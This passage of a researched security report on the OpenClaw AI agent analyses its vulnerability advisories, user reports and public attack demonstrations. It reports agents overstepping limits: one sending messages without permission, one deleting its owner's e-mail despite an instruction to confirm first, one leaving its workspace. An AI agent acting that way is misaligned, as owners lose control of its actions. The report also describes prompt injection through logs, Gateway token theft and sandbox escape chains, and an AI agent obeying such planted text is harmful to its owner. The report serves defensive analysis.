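5. Privilege escalation: the attacker gains wider rights, often by changing the rules on what the agent may run.
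6. Impact: the attacker steals data, installs lasting malware or reaches other users.

Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Suwansathit and colleagues added context manipulation because an attacker can steer an agent without running any code or breaking any rule.

A matrix shows the stages at which each surface could help an attacker. Sandbox flaws, for example, are marked only for privilege escalation and impact, so an attacker must first succeed at an earlier stage to use one. Communication between agents is marked at all six stages but has only one advisory. The marks record what the researchers consider possible, and the study does not count advisories by stage.

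### Why the flaws occurred

The study's conclusions about causes rest mostly on the February snapshot and on a close reading of the code changes that fixed particular flaws.

Three flaws in OpenClaw together turned a single tool call into full control of the host. A tool call could tell OpenClaw which Gateway to connect to, and the program accepted any address. It sent its access token while connecting, so whoever ran the server at that address could use the token to log in to the real Gateway as an operator. A Gateway route intended for running commands on paired devices also allowed changes to the list of approved commands. After such a change, the agent would run the attacker's command without asking.

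The developers of each part relied on another part to do the checking, and no single check covered the whole path from the tool call to the command. The maintainers now accept only addresses that the operator has configured, and they no longer allow approvals to be changed through the route for paired devices. None of the advisories was rated critical, so an operator who had installed only the fixes for critical flaws would have left the whole path open.

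This attack was harder than Suwansathit and colleagues' term "unauthenticated" suggests. The attacker had no password at the start but had to manipulate the model. Using the stolen token also required a connection to the Gateway, which in a regular installation listens only on the local machine.

The list of permitted commands failed because the program judged a command by its text. The operating system's shell interprets that text before running it, and its interpretation can differ from the program's. The maintainers fixed three such differences between 22 and 24 February:

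- The shell can join text that is split across lines, so it could run a command that the program had not recognised as one.
- Some programs contain many smaller tools. If the owner permanently approved one of those tools, the program recorded approval for the whole collection.
- Many tools accept shortened names for their options. The program blocked a dangerous option under its full name but not under the shortened one.

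The maintainers published these as separate bugs, and each fix worked for the bug it addressed. But adding more forbidden patterns cannot cover every way a shell reads text. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell. This would remove all flaws of this kind, though owners would presumably no longer be able to link several tools in one command.

Later records support this diagnosis. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today describes a flaw in OpenClaw's Windows companion program that let a forbidden command get past the check if it was joined to a permitted one. Version 2026.7.1 fixed the flaw, which affects only operators who have set up a restrictive command policy.

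The study also concludes that skills can act entirely outside the rules on commands. OpenClaw did not check skills for a signature before loading them. With the malicious finance skill, the agent passed installation instructions to the user, who carried them out, so there was no tool call for the command policy to stop. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and labelling their text to show the model who wrote it. Labels would help only if the model follows them, but review and signatures work before the text reaches the model.

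That skill became known through a public GitHub issue, not an advisory, so a count of advisories would have left out the main evidence for one of the study's three conclusions.

### What a count measures

Projects that attract more attention receive more advisories. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars by late August, and Steinberger calls every CVE against it "a career trophy". One maintainer told GitHub that some contributors ran automated systems that were "just mining everything for issues" and opened hundreds of pull requests each. An obscure agent with the same flaws would have attracted little of this work and so would have far fewer advisories.

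Searching with AI also raises the number of reported vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before, and Hackaday attributes the growth to AI tools. Microsoft's products are unlikely to have become eleven times less secure in a year. Attackers don't use most of the vulnerabilities these tools find. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them.

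The number of advisories also depends on a project's willingness to publish them. A project that fixes flaws quietly can have none, and its users will not know which updates are urgent. Steinberger argues that working in the open made OpenClaw safer more quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but operators could at least learn about a specific problem from each of the 535 published reports.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. Steinberger writes that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly by the end of April, and he credits the project's hardening work. Researchers may also have moved on to newer targets, or the security policy may have discouraged reports that it excludes.

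One mistake can produce many advisories. In the February snapshot, 13 of the 35 advisories about channels were issued because an adapter identified people by a name they could change. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, but OpenClaw also accepted the optional username. If an approved user gave up their username, the next person to claim it could command the agent. The developers had written an automated test to confirm that approval by username worked, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

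Suwansathit and colleagues think that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. Someone judging the quality of the design can therefore count the 13 advisories as one error, but the number that matters to an operator depends on the channels in use. A person who talks to the agent only over Telegram, for example, was not exposed to the same mistake in Google Chat.

Databases can also list the same flaw more than once. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* (2026) includes a withdrawn duplicate advisory about a flaw in which the program accepted people on one account after the owner had approved them on another.

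The project's scope rules are the main reason the totals leave some risks out. Only 2.3 per cent of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, although OpenClaw's own threat model ranks prompt injection among the highest risks and red-teamers often succeed with it. Most of these advisories concern text that OpenClaw itself put in the wrong place. In one case, it added a Slack channel's description to the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could edit the description could instruct the model with the operator's authority. In another, it stored messages sent from one agent session to another as if the user had typed them. The maintainers fixed the second problem by recording where each message came from.

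The policy excludes cases where the model simply obeys a hostile e-mail, so the 2.3 per cent figure cannot measure how often attackers could succeed through the model.

The current total is uncertain. Radical Notion, a site that tracks CVE records, counts 680 for OpenClaw and related products such as ClawHub. WatchStack, another tracker, had 992 by mid-June 2026. The larger figure may include duplicates or related products, because reaching it with distinct flaws in OpenClaw alone would have required the project to publish about ten advisories a day after the end of April. New records were still appearing at the end of September.

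Radical Notion's list of the most common weakness types fits the Texas study. Incorrect and missing permission checks come first, followed by requests to internal addresses and access to files outside the permitted folder.

At the end of April, 14 of the 535 published advisories were critical. Advisories may have become less severe overall since then. A later Trail of Bits audit found no critical flaws, but one audit is not a fair sample of what researchers report.

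### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. US civilian federal agencies must fix each one by a set date, according to ClearanceJobs. According to Hackaday, about 95,000 CVEs had appeared in 2026 by November, and only around 200 of them were in the catalogue.

Neither Radical Notion nor WatchStack shows any OpenClaw flaw in the catalogue, though WatchStack lists eight with public exploit code. If OpenClaw's CVEs entered the catalogue at the general rate, 992 CVEs would produce about two entries, with about a 12 per cent chance of none. With 680 CVEs, the chance of none would be 24 per cent. OpenClaw's absence is therefore consistent with attackers ignoring its flaws, but also with an ordinary rate of exploitation.

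Langflow's record is much worse. CISA added one Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in May 2025 and another, CVE-2026-33017, on 25 March 2026, according to SkillSafe's *Langflow Exploited in 20 Hours*. The second flaw was in a publicly accessible component that builds workflows. The component ran any Python code included in a request, without requiring a login or using a sandbox (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

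CISA added another entry, CVE-2026-55255, in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that CISA added CVE-2026-9198 in August, which again let attackers run code without logging in, this time by combining several of Langflow's functions. It affected versions up to 1.10.0, so operators who had updated to 1.9.0 in the spring were still vulnerable.

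Attackers mainly wanted the credentials that Langflow stores. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes how the security company Sysdig watched one attacker use CVE-2026-33017 to take keys for Amazon's cloud from the running program. The attacker checked that the keys worked, then used them to query the victim's storage, servers, logs and access rights. Forkast (2026) reports that in attacks VulnCheck had confirmed by September, attackers similarly collected secrets quietly and left the system running. Updating Langflow closes the flaw but does not cancel stolen keys, so exposed operators also need to replace them.

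n8n first entered the catalogue on 11 March 2026 with CVE-2025-68613. The flaw was in the feature that evaluates expressions inside a workflow, and it let a logged-in user run code with all the rights of the n8n program. The maintainers had fixed it in December, according to The Hacker News (2026), so it was a danger in March mainly to operators who had not updated for three months.

WASOC's *N8N Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from the government of Western Australia, lists the flaw, rated 9.9, alongside two others in n8n rated 9.9 and 10.0. Severity scores this close to the maximum give little help in predicting which flaw attackers will choose.

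The difference between Langflow and OpenClaw is probably due largely to how easily attackers can automate the attacks. Several Langflow flaws needed only a request to an exposed server, which a script can repeat across thousands of servers. Many OpenClaw flaws require an approved sender, a click by the owner or a manipulated model. In both OpenClaw records described above that include a CISA assessment, the agency judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

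Attacks on Langflow are also easier to notice, because security companies can record them on decoy servers, whereas an attack on a home computer through WhatsApp may leave no trace that anyone else can see. The catalogue is incomplete even for Langflow. Forkast counts 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have targeted, three times the number of CISA entries described here, and says 11 of them were identified in 2026.

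The catalogue also lists only vulnerabilities with a CVE number. The ClawHavoc campaign could not appear there, because it spread through skills that people chose to install.

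## What public issue reports and user forums show

People also write publicly, often on Reddit or GitHub's issue tracker, about malicious skills, unexpected bills and agents that act without permission. An advisory would never cover most of these problems. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) analysed 342 such reports about OpenClaw, sorted them by type of weakness and collected the advice that users gave one another.

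### How the researchers chose the reports

Researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026. With comments, the collection had 175,984 entries, too many to read, so they wrote a prompt to identify posts that raised security concerns. They developed the prompt on 20 example posts and ran it on two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. Two people then checked each of these, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 162.

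The filter's precision was 13 per cent. The false positives took up the researchers' time but did not distort the results, because people read every flagged post.

The researchers collected the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180 that described a concrete problem, 43 of which were still open. They excluded about half of the labelled issues, so counting labels alone would overstate the number of concrete problems.

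Starting from labels can also miss security issues that nobody labelled. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, searched 2.2 million discussions about AI projects and found explicit security keywords in about 1 per cent of them. A model trained to recognise security discussions identified 14 per cent. Their definition was broad enough to include some crashes, so 14 per cent may be too high for OpenClaw, but simple markers such as labels and keywords clearly miss many security discussions.

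### How many posts the filter may have missed

To look for missed posts, Akhond and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected. None was about security. By the 3/n rule for tests without a single failure, up to 1.5 per cent of the rejected posts could still be relevant, at 95 per cent confidence. If both models rejected nearly all of the posts that did not pass the filter, the calculation is:

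25,000 − 1,218 ≈ 23,800 rejected posts

3 / 200 = 1.5 per cent

1.5 per cent of 23,800 ≈ 357 posts

The filter found 162 relevant posts but could have missed another 357, in which case its recall would be 31 per cent (162 / (162 + 357)).

The paper reports a recall of 100 per cent, based on a separate sample of 100 flagged and 100 rejected posts. Eight of the flagged posts were relevant, and none of the rejected ones were. But rejected posts outnumber flagged ones by almost 20 to 1 in the full collection, so hundreds of relevant posts could have been rejected even though the sample contained none.

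The researchers also checked each model separately in the same way. Across all these checks, they read 500 rejected posts and found none that were relevant. Treating the 500 as a single sample, which is only roughly right, lowers the upper limit on missed posts to 0.6 per cent of those rejected, or about 143. The real number may be close to zero, but showing that it was no higher than 16, a tenth of the relevant posts found, would require reading about 4,500 rejected posts without finding a relevant one.

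The researchers kept only posts that both models flagged. The posts they missed are most likely among those that only one model flagged, which the check of 200 posts also left out. The researchers correctly describe their counts as lower bounds.

### How a report becomes a weakness type

The researchers gave each report one or more labels from the CWE catalogue. One Reddit post, which they call R004, complained of an exposed Gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging. The annotators separated the complaints and looked for the most specific weakness type that the post supported. Their labels included:

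- CWE-284, improper access control, because the Gateway was open without any control over who could use it.
- CWE-521, weak password requirements, for weak rules on passwords or pairing codes.
- CWE-778, insufficient logging, because there was no record of what the agent had done.

A report received a second label only if it gave evidence of a separate cause, so repeating a complaint did not raise the count. Many forum posts lacked technical detail and were assigned only a broad type.

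A label means that someone described a weakness of that type, but Akhond and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit it. The maintainers would probably reject a report about the exposed Gateway or the disabled sandbox in R004 under their scope rules, yet both can be counted among OpenClaw's weaknesses.

The annotators agreed exactly on 95 per cent of the posts and 97 per cent of the issues. This suggests that they applied the rules consistently, but it does not show that the reports were true. The percentages appear to cover only the 162 posts and 180 issues that were kept, so they do not measure how often the annotators disagreed about what to discard.

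### What people reported

The 342 reports produced 521 labels of 59 types, which the researchers grouped into eight categories.

| Category | What it covers | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Missing logins, weak permission checks, agents exceeding their permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | Untrusted content that affects the model or the code | 87 | 16.7% |
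| Execution | Unsafe skills, plugins and dependencies | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | Poorly protected credentials | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | Exposed services and requests to internal addresses | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | Runaway use of tokens, computing or storage | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

Permission problems are the most common, as they are in the advisories, where flaws in the Gateway and channels make up about half of the total. The percentages are shares of labels, and 63 per cent of the labels came from Reddit. The 162 Reddit posts produced 329 labels, about two each, while the 180 issues produced 192, about one each.

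The categories also mix causes with effects. Akhond and colleagues note that exposure often results from a failure in access or injection. One post, R003, received five labels because it mentioned credentials in settings files, browser tools on untrusted sites and leaking Gateways. A single open Gateway that reveals stored keys could add to the counts for both access and exposure.

To explain why familiar weaknesses become more serious in an agent, the researchers describe six mechanisms:

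- The agent treats an e-mail, web page or document as something to obey.
- The model uses a tool with wider powers than the user's request needs.
- Sensitive data in the agent's memory or context end up in its replies, logs or control panel.
- A third-party skill or plugin becomes part of the environment that the agent trusts.
- An agent that is always on repeats a failing task or keeps calling tools while nobody is watching.
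- Missing logs and approvals leave users unable to tell what the agent did or why.

The researchers derived these mechanisms by interpreting the categories and did not count reports for each one, so the list cannot be used to rank the mechanisms by how much trouble they cause.

### What users notice and what developers fix

Forum users mostly describe installing and running the program. One user connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it began sending messages without permission. Another user's agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Neither account mentions an attacker. The maintainers would probably not issue an advisory for either incident, and a test that measures only attack success would not count them.

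GitHub issues contain more detail about the code and how developers changed it. In one, users could not easily see approvals before the agent acted, so developers added a panel that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval. In another, poor logging made prompt injection hard to detect and analyse, so developers improved the logs. A third described how the Gateway's network address in Docker, its checks on local connections and its rules for pairing devices affected one another. A user would struggle to diagnose this interaction from outside, and a scanner that examined one setting at a time could miss it.

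The two groups can also mean different things by the same category. On Reddit, injection usually meant hostile text that might steer the model, while on GitHub it more often meant that the program failed to check or clean its input, which developers can fix in code. The 16.7 per cent for injection therefore does not measure how often users worry about prompt injection.

GitHub issues also have weaknesses as evidence. *How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?* (Bühlmann, 2021) examined 333 security reports closely and found that few included the data needed to reproduce the problem. Maintainers can also close a report because they do not plan to act on it, so a closed issue may not have been fixed. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) keeps only issues linked to a confirmed fix. That stricter rule would leave at most the 137 closed OpenClaw issues,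 and probably fewer.

### Second-hand reports

Akhond and colleagues quote seven posts to illustrate their weakness categories. Only the complaints about unwanted messages and the retry loop clearly describe the writer's own experience. The others are warnings or repeat what the writer had heard. R003, for example, mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", a figure that no user could get from a single installation and that presumably came from an internet scan. The post that gave the paper its title describes what a malicious e-mail "could" do. Seven quotations chosen as illustrations are not a fair sample, but they suggest that much of the Reddit data is commentary on other people's findings.

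Many users may discuss the same news story, which could inflate the counts. The researchers avoided counting a weakness twice within one report, but they do not describe merging posts about the same event. Ten posts about one malicious skill could therefore count as ten reports of unsafe execution. A better count would record whether each writer saw the problem first-hand and group posts that refer to the same source.

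The amount of discussion also depends on who uses a product. *Multiple social platforms reveal actionable signals for software vulnerability awareness* (Shrestha, Sathanur and colleagues, 2020) compared posts about known vulnerabilities on GitHub, Twitter and Reddit from 2015 to 2017. The document reader Acrobat had 213 more published vulnerabilities than the Linux system Fedora, but only 728 posts mentioned it, compared with 11,855 for Fedora. Reddit users mentioned 5,297 different vulnerabilities, the fewest of the three platforms, compared with 12,928 on GitHub.

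Some failures are also easier to notice than others. An owner will see a large bill but may never learn that a skill has copied her passwords. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that public sources may overrepresent visible failures and exclude both silent ones and problems inside companies. They also had no count of all OpenClaw users, so they could not estimate how likely an operator is to have a given problem.

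The study covered public discussion on Reddit and GitHub but not on Discord, where OpenClaw's README directs people with setup questions. Many reports of confusing settings may be there.

### Serious flaws are reported elsewhere

OpenClaw's security policy asks people to report vulnerabilities privately, which keeps the most serious flaws out of the issue tracker when reporters follow it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* suggests how much is missing from the tracker. Its dataset starts from 602 OpenClaw advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, more than three times the number of issues in the York study.

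*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) reports that some contributors disclose flaws publicly even where maintainers encourage private reports. OpenClaw's public issues are therefore a mixture of minor problems, requests for better protection and some flaws that should have been reported privately. Their severity is weak evidence of how severe OpenClaw's flaws are in general.

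Public reports can still give an early warning. Shrestha and colleagues estimated that nearly a quarter of the vulnerabilities discussed on the three platforms appeared there before they entered the US national vulnerability database, on average 87 days earlier. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the AI software package Ultralytics in which users noticed that the published package did not match its source code. The package contained a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and people worked out in the public discussion what had happened and how to limit the damage.

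### Reports about other AI projects

Few of the problems users report with coding agents concern security. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, classifies 66 bugs as security problems, or 1.7 per cent of the total. Two thirds of all the bugs involved features that failed or gave the wrong result. The study treats security as a single category, so it does not show whether access problems are also the most common kind among the security bugs.

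The closest comparison for a breakdown by type is a study by Nguyen and colleagues of AI projects in general. They read 753 security discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and assigned 1,525 labels. Their categories differ from those of the York study, so the rows below match the two sets only roughly.

| Subject | OpenClaw reports | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Access, configuration, networks and outside services | 39.5% | 21.0% |
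| Injection and code execution | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Disclosure of data | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Dependencies and add-ons | 11.7% | 13.2% |
| Credentials and secure communication | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Resources and memory | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | No category |
| Crashes from incompatible software | No category | 21.3% |
| Harmful or uncontrolled model output | No category | 6.6% |
| Integrity of data | No category | 1.9% |

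The clearest difference is that a higher share of OpenClaw's reports concern access and data disclosure. This is plausible, because a personal agent holds its owner's accounts and messages, while many of the other projects are models or code libraries. The crash category explains part of the gap in access. If crashes were excluded, the share for AI projects would rise from 21 to about 27 per cent, still well below OpenClaw's. The access row also includes outages of outside services, which have little to do with access.

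Dependencies and code execution have similar shares in both studies, and some operator mistakes are similar too. In one discussion that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a user of the image-generation program ComfyUI warned that people had unknowingly opened more than 1,000 installations to the internet by choosing a setting they did not understand.

Neither study asked operators which problems they had encountered. In a similar analysis, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) sorted 833 fault reports into 27 types, then asked 55 developers which types they had experienced. The developers had experienced 20 of them on average. A survey of OpenClaw operators could help separate common problems from those that people mainly read about.

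### The advice users give one another

Akhond and colleagues also went through the 1,787 comments on the 162 Reddit posts. They kept 315 comments with practical advice and sorted the 543 suggestions in them into seven groups.

| Advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | 27% | Give it a GitHub token that can only propose changes |
| Isolate it | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
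| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a trace of what it did |
| Vet skills and plugins | 12% | Write your own skills |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Use limited credentials for each service |
| Approve risky actions | 10% | Confirm changes before the agent makes them |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Keep the Gateway off the public internet |

These shares measure how often people gave each piece of advice, not how well it works or how many operators follow it. Restricting network access is among the least common suggestions, but it is the most urgent one for someone with an open Gateway.

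The details of a suggestion can matter more than the category it falls under. One user, quoted as an example of human oversight, tells the agent to ask for confirmation before it makes changes. If the software does not enforce this instruction, hostile text may cause the model to skip it. A read-only container keeps the agent from changing files on the machine, but the agent can still send their contents elsewhere unless the operator also limits its outgoing connections.

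Akhond and colleagues conclude that users are making up for missing safeguards and that developers should build these safeguards into the agent by default. The comments are modest evidence for this, since people give much the same advice about any powerful program. But two of the suggested protections, isolation and approval before risky actions, are off by default in OpenClaw.

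## Public demonstrations and real incidents

A Reddit user's warning about what a malicious e-mail could do is not evidence that the attack works, though the warning may be correct. In a demonstration, a researcher carries out the attack on a machine set up for the purpose. Success proves that this attack works on one version of the program under the test conditions. It does not show how many installations meet those conditions, or whether a criminal has ever used the attack.

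### A link that gave away the Gateway's token

OpenClaw's control page, which the owner opens in a browser, stores the token it uses to log in to the Gateway. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to this page could specify any Gateway address, and the page would immediately connect to that address and send the token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), whoever ran the server at that address could then log in to the owner's real Gateway, change its settings and run commands. GitLab lists a severity of 8.8. The attacker needed no account, but the attack worked only if the owner had previously logged in to the control page and then opened a crafted link or a malicious site.

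depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how the company found the flaw. Its AI system for analysing code followed the address through three parts of the program. One part stored the address, another started the connection and a third added the token. Each step is harmless alone, so a reviewer reading one file at a time could easily miss the problem.

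The severity of the token leak alone would have been debatable, because attackers could use it only against a Gateway they could reach, and most owners run theirs on a machine that outsiders cannot connect to. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher, then found by hand that the Gateway did not check which website a connection came from, so a malicious page could reach it through the owner's browser. With both flaws, Levin could run commands on the owner's machine moments after the page opened, without another click.

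The attack also removed two of OpenClaw's safeguards, the approval prompt and the Docker sandbox. The stolen token carried the right to change the settings for both, so Levin did not need to find a flaw in either. He told The Hacker News (2026) that these defences "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM" and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too.

The maintainers changed the control page so that it asks the owner before connecting to a new address. depthfirst also advises owners to replace their token if they suspect it has leaked. CISA assessed the flaw two days after the CVE record appeared. According to the copy of the assessment in GCVE (2026), CISA listed a proof of concept but no active attacks, and judged that attackers could not readily automate the method.

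### A password guessed from a web page

The new prompt stopped the control page from giving away its token, but a website could still get into a local Gateway by guessing the password. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes this attack, which Luz's company, Oasis Security, named ClawJacked. The attack relied on the Gateway allowing local connections unlimited password guesses and pairing them automatically. It also relied on the Gateway checking which website a connection came from only if the connecting program identified itself as one of OpenClaw's web interfaces. The developers had considered this check unnecessary for command-line tools and phone apps, but the Gateway did not verify that a program was what it claimed to be.

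The Gateway's exemptions for local connections were flawed because it checked only which machine a connection came from. A stranger's web page open in the owner's browser connects from the owner's machine, so the Gateway treated it as local. Browsers base trust on the site a page came from, so a stranger's page stays untrusted wherever it runs.

In the laboratory, Luz made more than 300 guesses a second. At that rate, a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute and a list of 100,000 five to six minutes. Other machines were limited to ten attempts a minute, followed by a five-minute lockout, so the longer list would have taken more than a month.

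The attack worked only against a password that a person had chosen. OpenClaw's tokens are long random strings, and at 300 guesses a second, trying every combination of even eight random lowercase letters would take about 22 years. Luz does not estimate how many operators used a password instead of a token. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations let a web page make the kind of connection the attack needed, while Safari blocked it. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* reports that the attack needed no user interaction, but the owner first had to open the malicious site.

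An intruder who guessed the password became an administrator. Luz lists what the Gateway offers an administrator, including the owner's conversations, messages sent in the agent's name, scheduled jobs and the rules for approving commands. The Gateway still hid stored secrets when it displayed its configuration, and a paired phone or computer still applied its own policy to commands. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours of the report.

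Both attacks showed that outsiders can reach a service bound to the local machine. Listening only on the loopback address stops other machines from connecting directly, but it does not block a stranger's code running in the owner's browser. Many operators probably thought this setting made them safe.

The two accounts also suggest that the maintainers fixed the problem piecemeal. Levin found around the end of January that the Gateway did not check which website a connection came from. By the time of Luz's paper in late February, it checked this only for web interfaces. If the maintainers added that check in response to Levin's report, they closed the path he demonstrated but left a similar one open.

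### Text planted in the log

The flaw that Eye Security reported in February 2026 could do harm only if the model made a mistake, which neither of the previous two attacks required. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the company's researchers installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac mini and asked the agent to help with set-up problems. The agent read its own log files to find the cause, and the researchers saw that the logs contained text supplied by outside programs.

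When a program connects to the Gateway, it sends details about itself. If the connection closed early, the Gateway copied those details into the log without cleaning or shortening them, even though the program had not logged in. A stranger could write nearly 15,000 characters into the log this way, plenty of room for instructions.

The text can do harm only if the stranger can reach the Gateway, the owner later asks the agent to look through the logs, and the model follows the instructions in them. The researchers got their text into the agent's context but could not reliably make the agent act on it. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a test in which the agent recognised the text as an attempted prompt injection, warned the user and refused. Eye Security does not name the model or give the number of attempts. Red-teamers have found large differences between models, so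 the refusal gives little assurance to an operator who runs a weaker one.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.1. The score is based on a small effect on data integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although Eye Security thought a misled agent might reveal what was in its context. The low score matches the researchers' results more closely than the harm a successful attack might cause.

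The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. They accepted the report even though the danger was prompt injection, presumably because OpenClaw itself had copied a stranger's words into a file that the agent might read. The advisory, which GitLab reproduces, never received a CVE number. Eye Security also recommended that agents not read raw logs containing outside text, which would protect against similar flaws elsewhere in the program.

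### Out of the sandbox

In April 2026, Cyera reported four flaws to OpenClaw's maintainers. An attacker who is already running code inside OpenClaw's sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection, can use them to reach the rest of the machine.

| Flaw | Cause | What the attacker gains | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | A file path can change after the program has checked it | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |
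| CVE-2026-44115 | The program and the shell interpret the same command differently | Stored keys and passwords | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | The program believes a process that claims to act for the owner | The owner's control over the Gateway | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44112 | A file path can change after the program has checked it | Writing files outside the sandbox | 9.6 |

In Cyera's chain, the attacker first collects files and credentials, then gains the owner's rights, and finally writes something outside the sandbox that survives a restart. CVE-2026-44118 resembles the browser attacks because OpenClaw again relied on a local program's description of itself. The attacker also needed a valid token for this step, so being on the same machine was not enough.

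The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws, which affected a sandbox called OpenShell and the local connection between OpenClaw and outside tools. The two file flaws therefore mattered only to operators who had set up the sandbox, since a default installation has none. The flaw with the highest score affected these operators, who had taken more precautions than most.

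Even that score is uncertain. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives two scores for each file flaw, probably from different versions of CVSS. The write flaw, the worst of the four, has scores of 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium), and the read flaw has scores of 7.7 and 6.3.

The number of OpenClaw servers on the public internet is a poor measure of exposure to this chain. An attacker cannot start the chain simply by connecting to a server, and an agent with no public address is just as vulnerable if it reads a hostile document or loads a malicious plugin. Cyera nevertheless calls the exposure "immediate and broad" because search engines list tens of thousands of these servers.

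### A harmless skill and a test on one Mac

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, now the project's security adviser, demonstrated how an attacker could exploit users' trust in the ClawHub marketplace. He published a harmless skill and inflated its download count to make it look popular. Developers in several countries installed it, and the skill sent him confirmation that it had run. A malicious author could have run harmful code on the same machines. The experiment showed that download counts did not indicate safety, because a skill's author could manipulate them, but it did not measure what share of users would install such a skill. At about the same time, the ClawHavoc campaign began spreading real malware through ClawHub.

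ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post, describes an October 2026 user test of OpenClaw 2026.9.3 running on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model on the same machine. The tester asked the agent to work with files outside its workspace, the folder it is supposed to use. The agent read, changed and deleted such files and ran commands on the host, but it refused one request to create a file.

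One success shows that nothing in this installation confined the agent to its workspace. The documentation would lead an operator to expect this result, and OpenClaw's built-in audit had reported as critical, before the test began, that the sandbox was off while the agent had access to the web. ClawBeat calls the result a "critical security vulnerability", but under the project's policy, an agent deleting a file at its owner's request is not a vulnerability.

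The test cannot show how often an agent would leave its workspace without being asked, or whether a larger model would refuse more often. The single refusal also does not show that OpenClaw prevents agents from creating files. The agent could already change and delete files in the same area, so the refusal probably came from the model and might not happen again. ClawBeat also identifies the model inconsistently, as Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters in one place and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion in another. Operators can learn more by running the audit command on their own machines.

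### What reaches the public

depthfirst, Oasis Security, Eye Security and Cyera all sell security products or services, and each of them promotes its business at the end of its account. Their interest in publicity influences which programs researchers examine and how alarming the headline is. It is less likely to affect the central claim, because the maintainers can run the attack themselves.

Failed attacks rarely become public, because researchers who test OpenClaw and find nothing have little to report. Eye Security published an attack that the agent resisted, but only because the researchers had also found a flaw in the logging. Even a long list of successful demonstrations therefore doesn't show how often attackers would succeed.

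A working exploit can still settle a dispute that a scanner's finding leaves open. Judging the critical claims in the report of 512 vulnerabilities required comparing them with the code line by line. The ClawJacked exploit showed that a web page could get into the Gateway, and the maintainers released a fix within a day. People can still disagree about how many owners had chosen a weak password.

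### Harm without an attacker

None of the four companies reports a victim of the attack it describes, and the best-known incident involving OpenClaw had no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her agent had begun deleting her e-mail although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She said the mailbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost.

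The evidence for this is Yue's own account, and nobody has published an independent investigation. Her explanation is plausible, because an instruction has no effect once it drops out of the context. The incident was a reliability error, not one of the four kinds of failure that an attacker can exploit. The story spread widely partly because of Yue's profession, and it doesn't show how often agents delete things by mistake.

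### Attacks through other people's software

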